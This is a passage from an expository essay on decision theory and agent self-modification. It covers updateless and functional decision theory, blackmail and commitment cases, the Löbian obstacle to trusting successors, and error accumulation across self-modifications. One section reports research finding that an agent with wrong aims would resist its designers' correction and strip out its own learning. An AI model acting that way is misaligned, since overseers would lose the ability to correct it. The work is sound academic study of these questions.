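A symmetrical version removes that difference. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying on tails has no effect on Omega's prediction of what the agent would have done on heads. The payers' success is harder to dismiss in this version because every one of them receives the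 money. But this doesn't settle the original case, in which half of the payers lose $100.

### Choosing a policy before looking

An updateless agent evaluates whole policies by the beliefs it had before its present evidence came in, picks the best policy, and then does what that policy prescribes for the situation it is in. If π is a policy, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w) × u(π, w)

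where P(w) is the chance it gave to the world's being *w* before it looked, and u(π, w) is what the policy yields in *w*. In the counterfactual mugging, V is 4,950 for paying on tails and 0 for refusing. The agent sees that the coin has landed tails, looks up what its policy says about tails, and pays.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. The grain trader's best policy, for example, is to follow the crop report. The agent uses the evidence to determine which part of its policy to carry out, but not to reconsider which policy is best. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent loses nothing by this, because it can always imitate an agent that revises its beliefs and then picks the best act, while the reverse isn't always possible.

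MacDermott and colleagues show that the agent has to choose a policy instead of an act and, at the same time, stop conditioning on what it has observed. They apply this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box if he expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that takes both boxes gets $11,000 on average. An agent that had bound itself to take only the full box would get $990,010 on average, as would one that never bound itself but acts as if it had.

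In a 2010 post, Fallenstein argued that self-modification is the correct justification for updateless choice. Fallenstein's later paper with Soares argues from CDT's own advice. Before the coin is tossed, a causal agent would pay to become an agent that hands over the $100. It would do the same for every similar game it could foresee, and the simplest way to cover the games it can't foresee is to become an agent that always follows the best policy. So a causal agent that could choose how its future self decides would, by its own standards, choose updateless decision-making.

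A follower of EDT has a similar reason to change. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, an investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows the truth, and can predict the investor perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. Once the message arrives, paying would be good news, because it would mean there was no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. In advance, the comparison looks very different:

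- Pay on receiving the message: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = an expected loss of $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = an expected loss of $0.6 million

The investor can't make a scandal less likely by being willing to pay. It only makes itself worth writing to.

Fallenstein's justification, however, supports only the policies that an agent would have adopted at some time when it could. An agent that rewrites itself on 1 March will pay an Omega who reads its code in April, but it has no such reason to pay one who read it in February. So the argument leads to Son of CDT, which is updateless only about what happens after its cut-off date.

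The agent must also decide what to disregard. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is odd. Someone who has calculated the digit knows that it could never have been even. To pay, the agent must choose its policy as if it had not done the arithmetic. It could let an earlier version of itself, with less time to calculate, choose the policy. That version may choose badly if it has too little time, but if it has too much, it will find out the digit. An agent under pressure to commit before its rivals faces the same dilemma. Kokotajlo's two machines, for example, committed themselves to incompatible ideas of bullying.

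### A blackmailer who reads the original code

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show what Son of CDT gets wrong. A researcher has written a virus that, if released, will cost him and a rich trading program at least $150 million each unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He can predict perfectly what a program will do by reading its code, and he is so risk-averse that he will release the virus only if he is sure of being paid. Once he has released it, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if the program can edit itself before he gets its code, CDT recommends becoming a program that refuses. He will then read the new code and not release the virus.

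In the "retro blackmail" version, the researcher already has the program's original code. The program knows this, and it can edit itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He allows for such edits in his prediction. If the original program would make itself refuse, he can tell, and he won't release the virus.

The program therefore seems to have every reason to make the edit. But let q be its degree of belief that the researcher will release the virus. He bases his prediction on the original code, so CDT treats q as unaffected by anything the program does now. In millions of dollars, its prospects are:

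- Make the edit and refuse to pay: −150 × q
- Leave the code alone and pay: −100 × q

CDT never favours the edit. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a program that is sure the virus is coming would even pay $49 million to avoid being edited, because it expects to save $50 million by being able to give in. The researcher works this out from the original code, releases the virus and collects his $100 million, whereas a program that would have edited itself loses nothing.

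Starting earlier wouldn't change CDT's answer, because the original code already exists when the program is switched on. But the people who write the code can still decide what the researcher will find in it, so if they use CDT, they will write a program that refuses.

Making CDT updateless is not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless causal agent would still pay the retro-blackmailer, because it believes its policy controls its own actions but not those of the program the blackmailer is studying. In MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, such an agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against its twin.

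Functional decision theory adds the missing step. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other. An agent that sees its choice in this way reasons that if it decides to make the edit, the researcher's model of it will produce the same decision. It therefore makes the edit, and the virus never appears.

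The idea is easy to grasp for calculators but hard to make precise for anything else. To evaluate an option it won't take, the agent has to imagine a fixed procedure giving an answer that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of this. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can say how an agent could learn the facts it needs by observation or experiment, even in principle. CDT has a clearer account of what depends on a choice, but an agent that follows it can do badly, as in the retro-blackmail case.

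### Is a rule defective if it recommends its own replacement?

Choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, and CDT recommends that a program expecting to meet Newcomb's predictor stop using CDT. One might expect the right standard for decisions to recommend itself. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "not self-recommending", a phrase they take from Skyrms and Meacham. A follower of functional decision theory who expects to meet the predictor has nothing to gain by changing rules. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in that theory's favour that its followers need no binding commitments, because they can adopt the best predisposition on the spot.

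A causal theorist can reply that it may be rational to turn oneself into almost anything if somebody rewards it. Examples include Kavka's bribe for believing that the earth is flat and the drug in Parfit's robbery. A rule may therefore recommend its own replacement only because someone rewards the change.

Any decision rule can face an offer of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose the act that comes first alphabetically. If a predictor gave a fortune to people who followed it and punished everyone else, an agent using functional decision theory would have as good a reason to switch to it as an agent using causal decision theory. So the argument can't be that a good rule never recommends its replacement.

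Its defenders have to restrict it to problems that are fair in Yudkowsky's sense, meaning that payoffs depend on what people decide and not on how they decide it. Newcomb's problem and the retro-blackmail case are fair in this sense, but the alphabet case is not. They claim that in fair cases, an agent using CDT would replace it with another theory, while an agent using their theory would keep it.

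This makes the argument stronger than the reply suggests, but it doesn't defeat a causal theorist, who will ask why the agent should count as responsible for predictions. From her point of view, CDT is consistent, because it evaluates each act by its effects, and editing the code on 1 March and taking a box in June are different acts with different effects. But she must accept that two agents with the same beliefs about the boxes, the same wants and the same options can be right to choose differently because one of them edited its code in time.

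The retro-blackmail case counts heavily against defending CDT on the more practical ground that its stability doesn't matter because an agent that starts with it will soon improve itself. The agent judges any change to itself by the standards it starts with, and by those standards it should keep the weakness that the blackmailer is exploiting.

### The great commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* is a more recent proposal for keeping the benefits of updateless choice without giving up CDT as a theory of rationality. In its opening example, Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing, if you can. The post suggests handling all such cases together through "the great commitment",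 which means committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to.

On this view, decision theory says which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" says how we should force our later selves to be irrational. A hitchhiker who has made the great commitment pays the driver while granting that it is irrational to pay. That is close to Parfit's position, except that Parfit's agents acquire one useful disposition at a time. The post claims that the commitment leads to the same acts as functional decision theory, without any claim that people can influence the past. (Its author thinks the framing ultimately fails and offers it mainly as a way to persuade sceptics.)

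The post describes the great commitment as tautologically good. It is good by definition to be committed to whatever it is good to be committed to, but which commitments are good depends on the date and beliefs from which one judges them. One reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet one or the other, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. The post proposing the great commitment leaves such details for later research, but an agent that commits before doing the research may find that it has committed to something foolish. One reader reported starting to make the commitment while another part of their mind screamed that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through.

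The date of a causal agent's commitment also matters, because a commitment made today can influence only predictions based on what the agent is like from today onward. According to the post, this hardly affects human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. That is plausible for real people, but the same reply can't be used in the post's hardest test case.

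### The Bomb

The test adapts a case that the philosopher William MacAskill devised against functional decision theory. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb, which will take you several hours to clean up. Omega, who died long ago, put a live bomb in the left box if it predicted that you would take the right box on seeing a bomb. Otherwise, it put nothing in the left box. Omega's predictions in this situation are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You see a bomb in the left box, and if you take that box, you will burn to death.

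Let the cleaning count as a loss of 1 and burning to death as a loss of D.

| What you do on seeing a bomb | Expected loss before Omega predicts | Loss once you have seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | about 1 | 1 |
| Take the left box | D / 10²⁴ | D |

If burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, the better policy is to take the left box. Almost everybody with this policy finds the left box empty and avoids the cleaning. But you have seen the bomb in it, so following the policy now means burning to death to avoid some housework. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left box. According to the post, MacAskill considers this a decisive objection to the theory, and Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the recommendation "insane".

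The great commitment leads to the same choice, but the explanation is different. The post imagines someone who made the commitment years ago, sees the bomb and desperately wants to take the right box. The person reaches for it but can't go through with it, out of loyalty to the earlier self who made the commitment, and takes the left box. On this account, taking the left box is irrational, but it is a consequence of a commitment that was worth making, and the person has been extraordinarily unlucky.

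This makes the act easier to understand, because people sometimes die for a promise, but it relies on the person having changed. A perfect decision-maker who merely announces that she is committed has made a resolution, and nothing stops her from taking the right box when she sees the bomb. The woman with the toxin couldn't form her intention just by seeing that it would pay, and the act here is far worse. The post acknowledges that the commitment must be a psychological change, and that whether anyone could keep it with her life at stake is an empirical question. Its everyday example is someone who tells herself at night to get up early and then does, but when the alarm rings, she probably still has her reason for getting up.

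If the person's hand stops short of the right box, the commitment works as an internal form of binding. If she now cares more about loyalty than about her life, she has modified herself, and taking the left box isn't irrational by her new preferences. The post seems to require something between the two, a person who freely chooses against everything she cares about. Critics find this kind of resolute choice hard to make sense of.

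Wei Dai, who devised the best-known updateless theory, objects to the proposal. He doesn't want to accept that we should force our later selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a theory on which we should always do what is rational. The post's author replies that rationality could have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. In the Bomb case, though, the two sides favor different boxes, and the person still has to take one.

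### A commitment nobody made

In the Bomb case, someone may actually have made a commitment. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent never had a chance to make one and can only reason that it would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked before the coin toss.

A reader of Nesov's post offers an everyday parallel. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. You never agreed to anything, but the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and many people would feel they owed him the money. Other readers replied that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and would like him to do the same again, and these reasons still hold after the ticket has lost. Neither applies in Nesov's case, because Omega won't return and nothing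 else depends on the payment.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni makes an argument about Newcomb's problem that would leave the agent no reason to pay. The earlier self would win if the predictor expected the later self to take one box, but the later self wins nothing by deciding to take only one. He sees no independent reason to judge winning from any perspective but the agent's own. He also thinks ordinary cases of following through on an intention don't support the opposite view, because usually either the agent has learned nothing relevant since forming the intention, or the intention has already settled what she will do.

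His argument is hard to answer on behalf of an agent that cares only about what will actually happen and judges acts by their effects. The agent would have agreed because agreeing served its interests at the time, but it has no present interest in honouring those past interests. Some agents do have a reason to pay now that doesn't depend on an imaginary commitment. One might care about how things would have gone had the coin landed heads. Another might suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, in which case paying could bring the real agent $10,000.

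An agent built to be updateless needs no such reason, because its rule already requires it to pay. Before the toss, a causal agent would pay up to $4,950 to become updateless, but once the coin has landed tails, it would pay up to $100 to avoid becoming updateless.

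## Building a successor one can trust: what perfect self-modification requires

The program that rewrote its decision rule before predictor B copied its code gained $979,000 on average, assuming the rewrite worked. An error in the new code might have left the program still taking both boxes, or no longer trying to make money.

### What has to go right

The program must be able to edit the part of itself that chooses its actions. If it can edit only the part that writes its messages, it can announce that it will take one box, but it will still take both. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that humans could in principle modify their own brain circuits, but have the knowledge and technology only for crude changes. Precommitment doesn't require this kind of access. Ulysses could have his crew tie him up with rope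 without knowing how his brain worked.

The program also has to know what the new rule will do in situations it hasn't thought of. Suppose the rule is "take one box whenever somebody has predicted my choice". This works with predictor B, but a swindler could set out the same two boxes with nothing in the opaque one, claim to have made a prediction, and keep the $1,000 that the program leaves behind. Precommitment carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because a bond usually governs one act and the signer has to foresee only what might happen before then. A new rule governs every later choice.

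The program must keep its aims when it modifies itself, except any it meant to change. A pill that made the hitchhiker love giving money away would get him out of the desert, but he might then give his savings to anyone who asked. Precommitment avoids this because it doesn't change preferences.

A program that modifies itself must also stop its old way of deliberating from overriding the new rule. Suppose the program adds the new rule but keeps a routine that compares its options just before it acts and switches to the better one. At the boxes, this routine will switch to taking both, because that is worth $1,000 more. The woman with the toxin has the same problem in the afternoon, when she has to decide whether to drink it. A bond, by contrast, leaves the old deliberation in place and works by making paying the cheaper option.

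The new self must also not change back. If the program still judged decision rules by the old standard, it would restore the old rule as soon as B had made his copy. A precommitment has to last too, but a lock or a contract can enforce it against the later self's wishes.

If the gain depends on other people, the change must happen before they act, and they must be able to detect it. Precommitment has the same two conditions. Column gains nothing from a secret device, and a bond signed too late won't bring the driver back. Ulysses and Eve don't need anyone to notice, because nobody's forecast affects what they get.

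A program can let others read its code, but this openness is risky. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that a real machine is part of the physical world, so outside forces might interfere with its workings as well as observe them.

### When the power to change oneself is harmless

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would do so to its own harm. In their model, an agent and its surroundings take turns. At each step, the agent chooses an act and any policy or utility function to use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies that utility by a constant γ below 1. The agent's total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

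In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. Measured by its current utility function, the program would average 0.6 a step if it made no change and 0.1 if it did, because it would then play carelessly. Whether it makes the change depends on how it values the future.

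| How the program values the future | Keeps its aims | Gives everything the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by the aims it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant: by its present aims, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic: by its present aims, foreseeing how it will play | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves its aims alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a best policy, every successor it actually adopts will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original aims. (A successor might still be disposed to act badly in situations that never arise.)

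To prove this, suppose that a possible successor would choose badly after a certain observation. The agent gives every observation some chance, so it would value adopting this successor less than keeping its present policy. An agent that chooses perfectly therefore won't adopt it. The same reasoning made a contract worthless to the grain trader. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one best policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every best policy, however it breaks ties.

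The theorem is consistent with the case of the causal program, which gains by replacing its rule, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's modifications affect what it observes only through its later acts. Nobody in their model reads the agent's code, so predictor B can't appear in it. In this setting, the ability to modify itself can neither harm a realistic agent nor give it a better policy. The theorem also assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't cover the agent with rewards on days 10 and 11, who would want to alter her later self.

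An agent that judges the future by its present aims preserves bad aims as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its aims to change as it learned, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove any built-in tendency to experiment, because experiments usually lower its expected utility.

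### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to foresee what its successor will do, which is difficult if the change is meant to make the successor cleverer. Fallenstein and Soares observe in a later paper that an agent that could predict its smarter successors' acts in detail would already be as smart as they are. An agent therefore has to reason about smarter successors more abstractly, a requirement known as the Vingean principle. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

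An agent that wants more certainty than this could insist on proof. Everitt and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the new code will do better. Suppose that a program, A, acts only when it can prove in a proof system, T, that the act is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A's goal is to hand over to a successor, B, that follows the same policy and also uses T.

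1. By inspecting B's code, A can prove that B will do something only if T proves it safe.
2. To license B, A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
3. A therefore needs to prove, for every act open to B, that if T proves the act safe, then it is safe.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T can prove X itself.
5. So A can't prove what it needs about an act unless it can already prove that the act is safe. It would have to check all of B's possible acts in advance, and the general licence would be useless.

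The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Write □X for "T proves X", and suppose that T proves □X → X. A standard construction gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → X.

- If T proves L, then T proves □L → X, because the two are equivalent.
- If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can check its own proofs. Putting these together, T proves X.
- T can reproduce the reasoning so far, so it proves □L → □X.
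- We supposed that T proves □X → X, so it proves □L → X, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
- It follows that T proves □L, and therefore X.

If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T could prove anything, including that 0 = 1. An outsider may still have excellent reasons to believe everything T proves, but A can't act on those reasons, because it acts only on proofs in T. A can't even approve its own continued operation overnight, since tomorrow it will act on proofs it hasn't yet seen.

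A could get round the obstacle by choosing a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can license a successor that uses T₉₉, which can license one that uses T₉₈. After 100 changes, the program uses T and can't license another successor. Starting higher in the series only delays this, because even if logicians extend the series beyond all the finite numbers, any descent through it stops after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though the changes may have been meant to make the program more capable.

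Fallenstein found a way to avoid fixing the number of steps in advance. Each program proves that its acts are safe if an unspecified number k is above zero, and k falls by one at each handover. An outsider can see that k could be arbitrarily large, so the number of trusted handovers need not be limited. It is unclear, though, what k would represent in the program's own reasoning.

Instead of demanding proof, A might settle for showing that B is at least as reliable as A, or it could estimate how likely B is to do well. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that an agent that reasons probabilistically would trust its successors.

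### Rules that approve of themselves

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport set out to show this in 2025 for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They study two forms of updateless choice that Wei Dai proposed.

An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the problems it faces are fair, meaning that its payoff depends only on its behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so the two have the same payoff. The co-authors find this result unsatisfying because such an agent settles everything in one calculation and leaves nothing for a later self to decide. They also doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that works this way.

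A more realistic agent waits until a situation arises and then picks the best response by its original beliefs, without being sure what it would do in other situations. But such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an experimenter might ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other try, it will press red on this one. It may therefore end up with only $5, so it could gain from a modification that made it press green.

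If we assume that such traps never arise, this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. But then its trust comes from an assumption that its decisions fit together, and not from anything it knows about how it decides. Demski and his co-authors therefore prove a further theorem about an agent that knows its decision rule but doesn't know which acts the rule will pick. The theorem has five assumptions:

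- A modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later doing what it would have forced.
- Each modification fixes the agent's act in just one other situation, and can't force further modifications.
- The agent knows that its later act will be whichever one its rule picks.
- It expects the act that its rule picks later also to belong to the best combination of present and later acts.
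- It expects that leaving the later act to a search for the best combination will turn out at least as well as the best combination itself.

A modification is therefore worth no more than the best combination of a present act and a later one. That combination is worth no more than the best present act followed by whatever the rule picks later. So the agent gains nothing by fixing the later act in advance.

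The co-authors present their theorems as sketches and admit that the limits on modification are severe. The second assumption rules out replacing a whole decision rule, which is the change the causal program would make. The theorem also requires the agent to form good expectations about its own expectations. The fifth assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, weakens this assumption by allowing the agent's expectation an error of up to ε. The error carries over without growing, so no modification looks better by more than ε. But the agent may always see some small advantage in modifying itself unless the error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

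Another difficulty, as with the digit of π, is that an updateless agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary. Demski and his co-authors want the agent to act on later information whenever that would benefit it. They illustrate this with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads.

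If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to pay if the chance of heads given those tosses is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the results. The co-authors don't yet know how to get similar behaviour from an agent that is uncertain about mathematics as well as coins.

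### Small errors and many changes

Even a tiny tendency to choose badly undermines the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but allow the agent to pick options whose expected value falls short of the best by up to ε. If the agent can't modify itself, its choices stay within ε of the best at every step. If it can, its expected shortfall at step *t* may be as large as

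min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

This happens because the agent discounts later losses. At the first step, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. The agent may tolerate any loss that counts as less than ε, so it may adopt a successor that will do great damage much later. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the bound on the loss at step *t* grows as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
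|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67, the agent may be losing everything it could have gained. But the expected loss, as judged from the first step, is never more than 0.01, because the agent gives little weight to anything so far away. The result matters most to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount rate only to keep its calculations manageable.

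Agents with slightly wrong beliefs or aims don't deteriorate in this way if they choose perfectly. With γ still at 0.9, an agent loses at most 0.2 if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, and at most about 1.65 if its probabilities are wrong by up to one percentage point. These bounds start higher than the careless agent's, but they don't grow, because an agent that optimises perfectly won't adopt a successor that looks worse by its nearly correct standards.

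The bounds describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent could do almost this badly, but they don't claim that every imperfect agent would. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at every step and that nobody corrects it.

Risks accumulate even without discounting. If each change carries an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of making 100 changes without any such error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the program would need to reduce the risk to about one in 10,000 per change. It is hard to be that confident without a proof, which is one reason to keep working on the Löbian obstacle.

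The program might be able to repair some of its errors. If a faulty change left it slower, or still taking both boxes, it would have a reason to try again. But if the change altered its aims, the program would judge the future by its new aims and protect them as carefully as it had protected the old ones.

The causal program needs only one change to prepare for Newcomb's predictor. If that change carries a 1% risk of a serious error, it is worth making unless the error would cost more than about $97 million. A bond with the same failure rate would usually be less dangerous, because a failed bond leaves the agent's mind unchanged.

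### Resolve, habit and promises

People can partly commit themselves, although they can't edit the part of themselves that decides. Their usual methods meet the conditions for self-modification to varying degrees.

| | Resolve | Habit | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes what decides | No | Slowly, through repetition | Not by itself |
| Predictable in new situations | Not very | Only if they resemble old ones | Depends on the wording |
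| Keeps aims intact | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Stops the old deliberation | No | Until something prompts a second thought | No, but may make breaking it costly |
| Lasts | Until one reconsiders | Fades with neglect | Until one breaks it or is free of it |
| Others can tell | Rarely | After watching for a while | They hear it, but may not believe it |
| Quick enough | Yes | Often not | Yes |

Habit comes closest to self-modification, because someone who has paid every debt for twenty years may hand over the money without considering whether to. But he must have formed the habit before he is stranded in the desert and needs a lift.

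Parfit's hitchhiker can make a promise quickly, but making it does not change what the hitchhiker will later do. A promise means more to people who learned as children to treat it as settling what they will do. Their upbringing changed them long before they needed it and prepared them for situations that nobody had foreseen. When they make a promise, they only have to say which act it covers.

How reliable a commitment must be depends on the problem. A man who keeps nine promises out of ten may still get his lift, because the driver would receive $900 on average. Eve would need a resolve that never weakened. The person facing the Bomb can't build a commitment through habit, because choosing to burn to death is not something anyone can practise.
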